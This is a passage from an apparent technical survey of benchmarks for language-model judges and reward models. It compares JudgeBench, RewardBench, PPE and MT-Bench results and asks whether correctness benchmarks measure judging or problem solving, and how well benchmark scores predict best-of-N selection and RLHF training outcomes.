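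Real judges differ in both ways, depending on the attribute. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons where each gave a consistent answer in both orders. Including two small judges with severe position bias lowers this to 83.6%. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found the first more insightful. Seven people who judged 21 contested pairs showed the same pattern, agreeing on 57.6% of winners and 92.8% of attributes.

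That average mostly reflects qualities that are easy to see. Judges that disagreed about the winner agreed 92.5% of the time about which answer was wordier, but only 66.0% about which had the correct final answer and 64.2% about which was more factually accurate. These figures leave out most of the difficult cases, since they only cover comparisons in which both judges had a consistent view. That was true of 9.9% of comparisons for final-answer correctness and 44.4% for verbosity. A correctness benchmark therefore tests one of the qualities judges perceive most differently, while a preference benchmark also tests whether a judge's priorities match the voters'.

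Judges' priorities vary a good deal. Weights fitted to different halves of one judge's verdicts were nearly the same, but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61. Gemma-3-27B gives empathy more weight than correctness. It had the highest MT-Bench score of the 21 judges and came fifth on both PPE Human and Arena-Expert, but it tied for thirteenth on JudgeBench and came seventeenth on PPE Best-of-K.

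The labels differ most clearly on length. The preferred answer tends to be the longer one in Nectar, whose preference labels come from an AI model, while the correct answer tends to be the shorter one in PPE Best-of-K. The rank correlation between the judges' scores on these two datasets is −0.52. Mistral-Small-24B comes first on Nectar with 73.9% and eighteenth on PPE Best-of-K, while Kimi-K3 comes first on PPE Best-of-K and nineteenth on Nectar. Mistral-Small-24B also has the lowest score, 29.7%, on *JudgeProfile*'s sample of RM-Bench, which uses only pairs of a plain correct answer and a more elaborate wrong one. The reversal is real, but it is between AI preferences and answer keys, so it provides little evidence about human voters.

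### Changing the weights

If a judge scores low because of how it weights the attributes, new weights should raise its score. The researchers tested this by keeping each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and fitting the 87 weights to part of each dataset's reference labels. They then measured accuracy on the rest.

Reweighting raised the judges' average accuracy on MT-Bench from 62.1% to 78.5%. Excluding the two smallest models, accuracy ranged from 50.6% to 73.6% before reweighting and from 76.0% to 81.4% after it. The judges' order also changed, and the correlation between their MT-Bench scores and their original JudgeBench scores rose from −0.11 to 0.65. So the Qwen judges already had the information needed to predict those votes, but combined it differently from the voters. Some of their misses may also have been ties, which the judges could declare but the reference labels never contain.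 Either way, a low MT-Bench score was poor evidence of what a judge could detect. Results on Nectar were similar. Excluding the smallest model, accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 73.9% before reweighting and from 73.0% to 78.4% after it.

On JudgeBench, by contrast, average accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.9%, and the strong judges lost the most. Kimi-K3 dropped from 93.5% to 80.5%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B rose from 60.4% to 75.3%. Some of the loss is probably due to overfitting, since the 87 weights were fit on only 463 training pairs. But a strong judge's own verdict on a hard question evidently contains information that a weighted sum of its attribute comparisons loses.

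The results don't divide neatly between the two kinds of benchmark, however. New weights raised average accuracy on PPE Best-of-K by 7.8 points, and Gemma-3-27B's from 56.8% to 71.8%, so poor priorities also lower judges' accuracy when the labels come from an answer key. The average gains on Arena and PPE Human were only 3.4 and 2.0 points. The best reweighted judge reached 67.2% on Arena, which suggests that much of what decides an individual vote isn't part of any general set of priorities.

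A gain from reweighting doesn't prove that a judge has become more reliable. The largest gain, from 65.1% to 94.4%, was on RM-Bench. The plainer answer is correct in every pair of that sample, so the fitted weights could succeed by favouring plainer answers. *JudgeProfile* gives this as a plausible explanation.

The attributes also don't explain all of the disagreement between judges. Even when two judges shared at least 20 consistent attribute comparisons and agreed on every one, they picked different winners 14.5% of the time. The rate was 9.8% on JudgeBench and 18.7% on Arena. The judges may weight the attributes differently, but the disagreement could also come from random variation, qualities missing from the list, or differences in degree that a "more or less" comparison doesn't record.

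### RewardBench against JudgeBench

Li and colleagues compared a different group of judges to find out when JEV, which costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, can replace GPT-6 Astra, which costs about $12. They tested 15 language model judges and two reward models on 1,500 RewardBench pairs and the 350 JudgeBench pairs written by GPT-4o. Each judge evaluated each pair once, with the answers in random order.

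| Judge | RewardBench | Rank | JudgeBench | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 1 | 87.4% | 6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen, 8B) | 94.0% | 2 | 71.1% | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 3 | 93.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 92.8% | 4 | 74.3% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 6 | 93.1% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 6 | 90.9% | 3 |
| JEV | 92.5% | 6 | 78.6% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 8 | 88.9% | 4.5 |
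| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 9 | 76.0% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 10 | 88.9% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 11 | 71.7% | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.1% | 12 | 77.4% | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 13 | 64.0% | 16 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.9% | 14 | 71.1% | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.5% | 15.5 | 66.9% | 15 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 87.5% | 15.5 | 72.3% | 11 |
| PairRM | 65.5% | 17 | 54.3% | 17 |

The squared rank differences add up to 315, so ρ = 1 − 1,890/4,896 = 0.61. Skywork-Reward-V2 alone contributes 132 of the 315, and without it the correlation is 0.77. Leaving out PairRM instead, an older reward model that came last on both benchmarks, lowers the correlation to 0.54. In *JudgeProfile*, whose judges include several very weak language models and no reward models, the same two benchmarks correlate at 0.84. A single correlation between two benchmarks therefore depends as much on the judges in the sample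 as on the benchmarks.

Saturation accounts for a large part of the disagreement between the benchmarks in the JEV study. Nine judges score between 92.1% and 94.3% on RewardBench, where each score has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so most of their order is uncertain. On JudgeBench, the same nine are spread over 22 points. JEV and GPT-6 tie on RewardBench, so a buyer relying on that benchmark alone would choose JEV, which costs 277 times less. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 is more than 14 points ahead of JEV, mainly on questions where a judge has to work out the answer, and human reviewers of the disputed pairs nearly always agreed with GPT-6.

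RewardBench also represents preference benchmarks poorly, because it mixes preference labels, safety rules and checked answers. JEV and GPT-6 tie overall, but JEV leads by 6.9 points on the ordinary chat pairs and trails by 6.0 on the mathematics pairs. The correlation of 0.61 is therefore between an easy, mixed benchmark and a hard one that tests correctness, so it can't isolate the effect of using preference labels.

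Skywork leads GPT-6 by only 1.5 points on RewardBench but trails it by 22 on JudgeBench, a gap far too large to be sampling error. These scores are consistent with a reward model that has learned to recognise the kinds of answer RewardBench labels as better but can't solve hard problems as well as GPT-6.

### Reward models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% did not consistently improve results on seven newer benchmarks. They also describe the correlations between benchmarks as weak.

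Published scores for 24 earlier reward models, all trained on pairs of answers to score the preferred one higher, allow a comparison between human votes and answer keys as labels. JudgeBench has a rank correlation of 0.46 with PPE's human votes and only 0.51 with PPE's correctness section, although that section and JudgeBench both use answer keys. The 0.46 is therefore weak evidence of a divide between preference and correctness. These models are too similar for JudgeBench to rank reliably, with scores from 57.5% to 70.2% and a margin of error of about five points on each. Many also have similar origins, since 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench build on the same base model or on very similar training data.

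RewardBench is the exception here too, correlating at 0.16 with PPE's human votes. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ranks third of the 24 models on RewardBench, with 94.4%, but last on both PPE's human votes (52.3%) and JudgeBench (57.5%). The model's training probably suited RewardBench in particular, since a trade-off between the two kinds of label wouldn't explain low scores on both.

Better training can raise both scores together. Liu and colleagues trained eight new reward models, which score from 65.3% to 79.8% on PPE's human votes and from 65.0% to 83.4% on JudgeBench, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two. Land and Bikel found evidence that one of these models agrees too often with faulty labels, so its exact scores should be discounted, but both scores also rise together among the smaller models.

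The way the team collected its labels helps to explain this. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and use a language model to run any code and see whether it worked. The labels still recorded human preferences, but they were based partly on these checks. In a comparison of annotation methods, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had guidance on what to look for in each pair, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, including the outside tools. How the labels were made therefore matters more than whether a dataset is called "preference" or "correctness". Careful preference labels can carry a good deal of information about correctness, more than quick votes on hard questions do.

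### The same judge under different procedures

Comparing scores across papers can create reversals unrelated to the labels. *JudgeProfile* reports 90.9% on JudgeBench for Qwen3.6-27B, while Li and colleagues report 72.3%. The difference of almost 19 points is larger than the gap between most pairs of judges in either study. Li and colleagues forbade a written rationale and counted failed calls as errors, and this model's calls failed more often than those of any other model they tested. *JudgeProfile* also used a different set of response pairs. It used 617, so the set must have included some written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as those by GPT-4o.

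The same verdicts can rank judges differently depending on how the category scores are combined. Tan and colleagues pool all 350 JudgeBench pairs, so knowledge questions make up 44% of the score. Liu and colleagues give the four categories equal weight, which lowers knowledge to 25% and raises coding from 12% to 25%.

| Judge | All pairs pooled | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 80.9% | 86.2% |
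| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 76.6% | 81.9% |

The reward model is stronger than o3-mini (medium effort) on knowledge but weaker on code, so which of them scores higher depends on which of the two rules is used.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model that produces a distribution of scores for each answer, and compares it with ArmoRM, an older model trained on the same data. The new model did better on PPE's human votes (62.5% against 60.6%), PPE's correctness section (63.8% against 61.4%) and JudgeBench (58.6% against 53.2%), which suggests that one change in design improved both kinds of judgment. But that conclusion could depend on how ArmoRM was tested, because Liu and colleagues had reported 59.7% for it on JudgeBench. Measured against that figure, the new model does better on human preference but slightly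 worse on JudgeBench, and a reader could mistake the result for a trade-off between pleasing people and being right.

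## Whether correctness benchmarks measure judging or problem solving

JudgeBench and PPE Best-of-K rank *JudgeProfile*'s 21 judges in nearly the same order. But both draw on exam questions, so they may simply rank models by how well they solve such questions. A judge that can solve a multiple-choice question can work out the answer and pick the response whose last line matches it, hardly reading the rest. If judges do this, a correctness benchmark is really a reasoning test, and an ordinary exam score would be just as informative about a judge.

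Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, describe this strategy mathematically. Their judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability c, and approves a response that gives the same answer. Suppose there are k possible answers and the judge's mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones. If the judge guesses whenever its own answer matches neither response, it picks the right response from a pair with probability

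½[1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

A judge that solves half of a set of ten-option questions would be right on 72% of pairs. A judge that solves a tenth of them, the rate expected from guessing, would be right on 50%.

The judge does worse if it tends to make the same mistake as the writer of the wrong response. If the judge solves a question correctly with probability c and its answer matches the wrong response with probability ρ, its accuracy at judging pairs is ½(1 + c − ρ). When all its mistakes match, ρ = 1 − c and this accuracy is c, the same as its accuracy at solving the questions.

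### The same model as solver and judge

Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges. All four models are now long out of date. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of questions the model solved, and the second is the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
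|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.6 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

The original paper almost certainly swaps Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics by mistake. The mathematics score it reports, 63.27%, is impossible on the 56 mathematics questions but matches 62 correct answers on the 98 reasoning questions. With the scores swapped back, the number of mathematics pairs Llama judges correctly is only one more than the number of mathematics questions it solves.

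The overall scores for solving and judging are close for three of the four models, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. Four models are a small sample for that conclusion, and the two scores are not on the same scale, because guessing would score 10% on a ten-option question but up to 50% on a pair. GPT-4o's solving score was also bound to fall in the middle range, because the benchmark kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others.

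All four models were better at judging than solving in mathematics, by 1 to 15 pairs out of 56, but worse in coding, by 6 to 16 pairs out of 42. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot. Comparing final answers is also harder in coding, because two correct programs can look completely different. A judge that has written a working program still has to trace what the two candidate programs do. Two-order scoring probably explains some of the coding gap too, since it applies only to judging.

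### Question by question

Even if a model has the same average accuracy at solving and judging, it may not solve and judge the same questions correctly. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the two on individual PPE questions and found that models misjudged 14.9% to 35.2% of the questions they had solved.

In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this problem by itself, but as a judge it approved a response that wrongly halved the x-coordinate to get (2, 2), and criticised the correct response for using (8, 2).

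Part of this gap would appear even in a judge that made full use of its problem-solving ability. A model's outputs vary between attempts, so a model that solves a question 60% of the time may succeed when answering it and fail when judging it. If it guesses after a failed attempt, it will misjudge 20% of such questions that it had answered correctly.

A training experiment suggests that chance does not explain the whole gap. Sun and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write its own solution before each verdict and varied what they rewarded.

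| Reward | PPE correctness accuracy | Solved questions misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| Correct solution only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Correct verdict only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Rewarding only correct solutions made the model a worse judge, while rewarding both correct solutions and correct judgments worked best. A model evidently has to learn to use its own solution when it judges.

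It is harder to tell how much worse a model judges answers to questions it cannot solve. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models mark single answers as right or wrong. They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of approved answers that were right with the share of right answers that were approved. On MMLU-Pro, F1 scores were 86% to 91% on questions the judges had solved and 33% to 55% on the rest.

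A judge that approved every answer could produce the same pattern, so this evidence supports the objection less strongly than it seems to. Questions that the judge solves tend to be easy for other models too. If 90% of the answers to those questions are right, approving them all gives an F1 of 95%. If only 20% of the answers to the other questions are right, approving them all gives an F1 of 33%. The real judges did lean toward approval, and on average the share of answers they approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right.

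To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. Let G record whether the judge solved the question, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the answer it judged was right. With r for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the correlation between solving and judging after allowing for A is

(r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √[(1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)]

If the three correlations were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, for example, the result would be only 0.14. Lin and colleagues found that the remaining correlation was generally weak. It should be strong if a judge always compares answers with its own, because such a judge would approve a right answer only when it had solved the question itself. Giving each judge its own earlier answer as a reference raised the correlation by an average of 0.35, so the judges had not been making this comparison consistently before the prompt called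 for it.

Grading by one's own answers can also skew scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking others. This overrated models weaker than the judge, because they shared some of its mistakes, and underrated stronger ones, because they were marked wrong whenever they solved a question the judge had missed.

Chen and colleagues treat their formula as an upper limit on how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. On research mathematics questions with five options, Claude Sonnet solved 27%, which implies a limit of 54%, and its scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one 49% of the time. On factual questions it solved 57%, which implies a limit of 78%, and it ranked the right answer higher 73.5% of the time. These results are consistent with the limit but are weak evidence that the judge works by solving the problems,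 because a judge that guessed would also stay below the limit.

Claude Haiku scored 79% on graduate science questions, above its limit of 69%. Three of eight results for other judges on factual and science questions also exceed the limits given by the same formula. All four results come from comparing answers to different questions, where a judge can do well just by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions. Comparing only answers to the same question lowered Claude Sonnet's result on factual questions from 85.5% to 73.5%. Recognising easy questions does not help on JudgeBench, because both responses in a pair answer the same question.

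### Reading a verdict and deriving one

Li and colleagues compared JEV with GPT-6 Astra and showed which kinds of judgment depend most on solving the problem. They grouped the pairs and single answers by skill across several benchmarks and distinguished verdicts a judge can see directly in the text from verdicts it has to derive.

| Skill | JEV's accuracy minus GPT-6's, in points |
|---|---|
| Chat quality | +2.2 |
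| Refusing harmful requests | +2.0 |
| Factuality, with evidence supplied | −1.1 |
| Answering harmless requests | −1.6 |
| Expert knowledge | −7.0 |
| Code | −12.9 |
| Mathematics | −14.3 |
| Logic puzzles | −27.6 |

The first four differences are small, and sampling error could explain each of JEV's leads. JEV only has to compare an answer with the evidence provided to judge factuality, but it has to work through the clues to judge a logic puzzle. It scores 68.4% on logic puzzles, compared with 95.9% for GPT-6.

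Within a single subject, the gap also depends on what the judge has to do. JEV matches GPT-6 on RewardBench's code pairs but trails it by 16.7 points on RM-Bench's code pairs, where the judge has to trace the program, as it does on JudgeBench's. In the blind human review of disputed JudgeBench pairs, GPT-6 won 27–0 on reasoning, 9–0 on coding and 7–0 on mathematics, so label errors do not explain the gap on that benchmark.

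Li and colleagues also measured each item's difficulty by counting how many of 13 other language model judges got it wrong. On the 3,286 items that all 13 judged correctly, JEV scored 99.8% and GPT-6 99.7%. On the 311 items that at least ten got wrong, both scored 9.6%, but many of those items' labels are questionable. JEV scored 13.1 points lower than GPT-6 on items that three to five judges got wrong, and 15.3 points lower on items that six to nine got wrong. On JudgeBench alone, those gaps were 28.9 and 42.2 points.

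Some pattern like this was inevitable, because the items on which other judges disagree are the ones where a strong judge can do better. But the gaps on JudgeBench are strikingly large, which suggests that the benchmark separates judges mainly by whether they can work out an answer that weaker models miss. JEV cannot write out a derivation, whereas GPT-6 can reason before it answers.

### Judges with a reference answer

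Giving the judge the correct answer removes most of the need to solve the question. When Sun and colleagues did this, all the models they tested judged with about 95% accuracy, although their accuracy had differed widely without the answer. Most of the original differences must therefore have come from the models' ability to find the answer. This is the best evidence for the objection that correctness benchmarks measure problem solving.

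*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) separated the questions each judge could answer from those it could not. Financial professionals wrote 160 of the questions with full solutions and checked models' answers to them. The other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Five judges compared right and wrong answers with no reference, with their own answer as a reference, or with a solution written by a person.

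The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance much as Scott's π does. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own answer | Human solution | Could not answer: no reference | Own answer | Human solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
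| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On questions a judge could not answer, giving it a human solution raised agreement by at least 0.42. Giving it its own answer never helped on these questions, and lowered agreement for four of the five judges because it anchored the verdict to a mistake. With human solutions, even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better on the questions it had missed than GPT-4o did on its own missed questions without a reference.

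The reference answer has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, the five judges' average agreement was 0.69 when they were given human solutions as references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, and 0.46 with no reference. Subtly wrong references lowered it to 0.21, below the 0.50 for an irrelevant solution to another question. Such errors occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench were wrong or rested on invalid reasoning.

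A weak judge without an answer key can badly misjudge a model's accuracy. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on numerical questions about solar cells. The systems under evaluation answered 20.4% of the questions correctly, and a judge with the key estimated their accuracy at 20.1%. Without the key, two small open judges estimated it at 48.4% and 62.1% because they accepted about half of the wrong answers.

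A judge with a trusted answer key only has to check answers, and JudgeBench scores are a poor guide to how well it does this. Li and colleagues had 15 language model judges compare 150 multiple-choice replies with a trusted answer key. Fourteen of the judges agreed with the labels on 92.0% to 96.7% of replies, though their JudgeBench scores range from 66.9% to 93.1%. GPT-OSS 120B trails GPT-6 by 22 points on JudgeBench but by only 1.4 points on this task. Anyone with an answer key can therefore save money by using a cheaper judge, provided they test it on answer checking.

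*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with at most 14 billion parameters, all given reference answers. The best, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. In mathematics, eight of 13 judges did better when limited to a ten-token verdict than when they reasoned at length, which makes sense if the task is only to match two numbers. The top judges scored 92% to 97% in mathematics but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A judge with the reference answer should not need common sense to mark a response, so these errors suggest that some judges compared the answers badly or overruled the reference, or that the program that set the labels processed some answers incorrectly.

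Skill at checking answers against a key also transfers poorly to other kinds of judging. Phi-4 fell to ninth place when the same judges scored MT-Bench conversations for overall quality. The judges were measured there against the scores of two much larger models, so the result shows that the tasks differ but not which judge people would trust.

### Testing the two skills separately

Defenders of correctness benchmarks can reply that working out the answer is part of judging. People often use a judge because they have no answer key, and a judge choosing among several solutions to a new problem needs to pick the right one. This is a good reason to withhold the key in a benchmark meant for such uses. But it does not show that the score provides any information beyond an ordinary exam score, or that it measures the ability to find faults in a response.

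Finding a fault can be easier than solving the problem. Chen and colleagues restrict their model to single-answer questions judged without a rubric or outside evidence. They point out that a judge can sometimes reject a response because the units are wrong or one step of a proof fails. A judge that can spot such errors could correctly judge answers to questions it cannot solve.

A better test would have the judge answer each problem before seeing the responses, then sort the pairs by which response matches its answer. A judge that only solves the problem and compares answers would choose the matching response even when its own answer was wrong.

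| The judge's own answer matches | Accuracy from solving and comparing alone | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The right response | 100% | The judge fails to use an answer it can work out |
| The wrong response | 0% | The judge corrects its mistake after reading the responses |
| Neither response | 50% | If higher, the judge can spot faults without solving the question |

The judge should answer each question several times, and only questions it always answers the same way should count. Otherwise chance would put some questions in the wrong group, as it does in Sun and colleagues' results. A question should count as unsolved if the judge doesn't finish its answer. Claude Sonnet's accuracy on the graduate science questions was 84.0% when Chen and colleagues ignored unfinished answers, but 62.6% when they counted them as failures.

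Krumdick and colleagues' results give slight evidence of the skill in the last row. GPT-4o and Llama agreed with the experts more often than chance on questions the models could not answer, even without a reference. But each pair of answers came from two different models, so the judges may have recognised the stronger model's writing. JudgeBench's pairs avoid this shortcut.

Code needs a different design, since a program has no final answer to match. Researchers could compare judges that solve the same share of problems and see whether some are consistently better at judging. For mathematics, they could use pairs in which both responses reach the right answer but only one uses sound reasoning. Comparing final answers would not help a judge choose between them, but someone would first have to check the reasoning to label the pairs.

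## Which benchmarks predict results when judges are put to use

Benchmark scores are used as a substitute for measuring how well a judge or reward model selects answers, guides training or ranks models, because they are easier to obtain. To test how well the scores predict these results, several teams have used small groups of reward models in practice and compared their performance with their benchmark scores. Most teams report Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like a rank correlation but uses the scores themselves instead of their order.

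### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The preference half of PPE contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 leading models of the time, in more than 121 languages. Ties don't count towards a reward model's accuracy on these votes.

The correctness half uses five tests with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). For each of 2,555 prompts, one of four models wrote 32 answers. The researchers generally dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, partly to remove lucky guesses.

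With 32 answers per prompt, they could measure selection as well as pairwise accuracy. Let S be a random sample of K answers, R(s) the reward model's score for answer s, and g(s) 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best-of-K score is the expected value of

g(arg max R(s)), over all s in S

This should rise with K, because a larger sample is more likely to include a right answer, but it can fall, because the sample is also more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. It fell for many of the reward models on the programming problems. Preferring longer answers did not help on the correctness half. A dummy reward model that did this got 46% of the correctness pairs right, and only 31% of the programming pairs.

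To measure results in use, the researchers trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The base model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Arena users and the rest from MMLU-Pro and MATH. Each reward model ranked the answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired the top answer with another from a random place in the ranking. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better answer of each pair and less likely to write the worse one. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with some models without this training, and the whole group received 12,190 votes.

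| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |
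| None (base model) | | 1178 |

The choice of reward model mattered, but not enormously. The top trained model scored 44 points above the bottom one, so it should win about 56% of votes between them. Each score has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so the last four reward models can't be told apart, and none of them clearly improved on the base model.

Accuracy on the human votes best predicted these scores, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. Based on the figures in the table, the correlation for accuracy on the correctness pairs is about 0.60. RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores, although the researchers had picked popular reward models that did well on it, so the models' RewardBench scores varied little.

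In the preference half, a reward model's accuracy on single votes was related to the outcome, but its ranking of the 20 models had almost no relation to it. This is probably because training uses verdicts on individual answers, so mistakes that cancel out in a ranking still harm training. A reward model's scores on its weaker categories of prompt also predicted the outcome better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

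Nine reward models are too few to establish that preference accuracy is a better predictor than correctness. The correlation is 0.77 for preference accuracy, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.95, and 0.60 for correctness, with an interval of about −0.1 to 0.9. Leaving out Athene-RM-70B alone lowers the correctness correlation to about 0.33.

### Votes as both predictor and outcome

Even a clear win for preference accuracy would have been unsurprising, because the outcome was also a preference vote. Chatbot Arena supplied the votes in the benchmark, seven-eighths of the training prompts and the votes on the trained models. If Arena users share a preference unrelated to correctness, a reward model that scores responses the same way will do well on the benchmark, and the models trained with it will do well in the votes.

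Frick and colleagues partly tested this by recalculating the Arena scores while controlling for length and Markdown formatting. The correlations with the preference half fell slightly, while those with the correctness half stayed the same. A shared liking for long, formatted answers therefore explains only a little of the preference half's advantage. The test doesn't cover other kinds of appeal, such as the authoritative tone that misled Hosking and colleagues' raters.

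The preference half may also predict better because its prompts cover the same kinds of requests that Arena users make, such as advice and stories, which the five exam-like tests leave out. That could be true whatever the quality of its labels. Separating these explanations would require prompts with both preference and correctness labels, and trained models scored on answer keys as well as votes, whereas this experiment used only votes.

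### Best-of-N selection with task scores as the outcome

The experiments that Malik and colleagues ran for RewardBench 2 come closer, because most of their outcomes are scores on tasks with checkable answers. For best-of-N selection, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests. Six of the tests cover mathematics, code, factual recall, reasoning and instruction following, and the seventh, AlpacaEval 2, uses a language model judge. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt.

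Across 113 reward models, a model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average score of the answers it picked. The Factuality set was the best single predictor, and the Math set predicted results in mathematics and code especially well. The number of models makes this correlation much more reliable than one based on nine.

But the researchers deliberately took all the answers from one fairly weak model. When they tried stronger models, more of the 16 answers were right, so the choice of reward model made less difference and results on the seven tests no longer correlated with one another. The 0.87 therefore applies when the model makes enough mistakes for selection to matter.

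Anyone who needs a judge to select answers can also test that ability directly. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) scores judges on choosing among finished answers, guiding a search through partial ones, and giving feedback that a model uses to revise its answer. Judges that did well at choosing among finished answers also tended to do well at guiding a search, which takes far more computing power to test.

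### Where accuracy stops predicting training results

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, the model writes new answers throughout training and learns to write more like those that score highly, with a penalty for becoming too different from the original model. Frick and colleagues instead used DPO with a fixed set of answers. Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO training.

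| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

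In the first group, RewardBench 2 scores differ by almost 19 points, but the trained models differ by only 1.2. A very low benchmark score is therefore a useful warning, but above about 50, a higher score brought no gain. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, yet training with them barely improved the model.

To explain the gap, Malik and colleagues argue that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the model it trains and should have learned from similar prompts. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, so a difference in later training alone was apparently enough to matter. The gap remained when the researchers reran the Llama-based reward models with a weaker penalty for drifting. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the reward model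 itself.

The lineage explanation fits the results, but it rests on three reward models and one starting model. A stronger test would also train Llama 3.1 Instruct with both kinds of reward model. If lineage is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should do better in that test.

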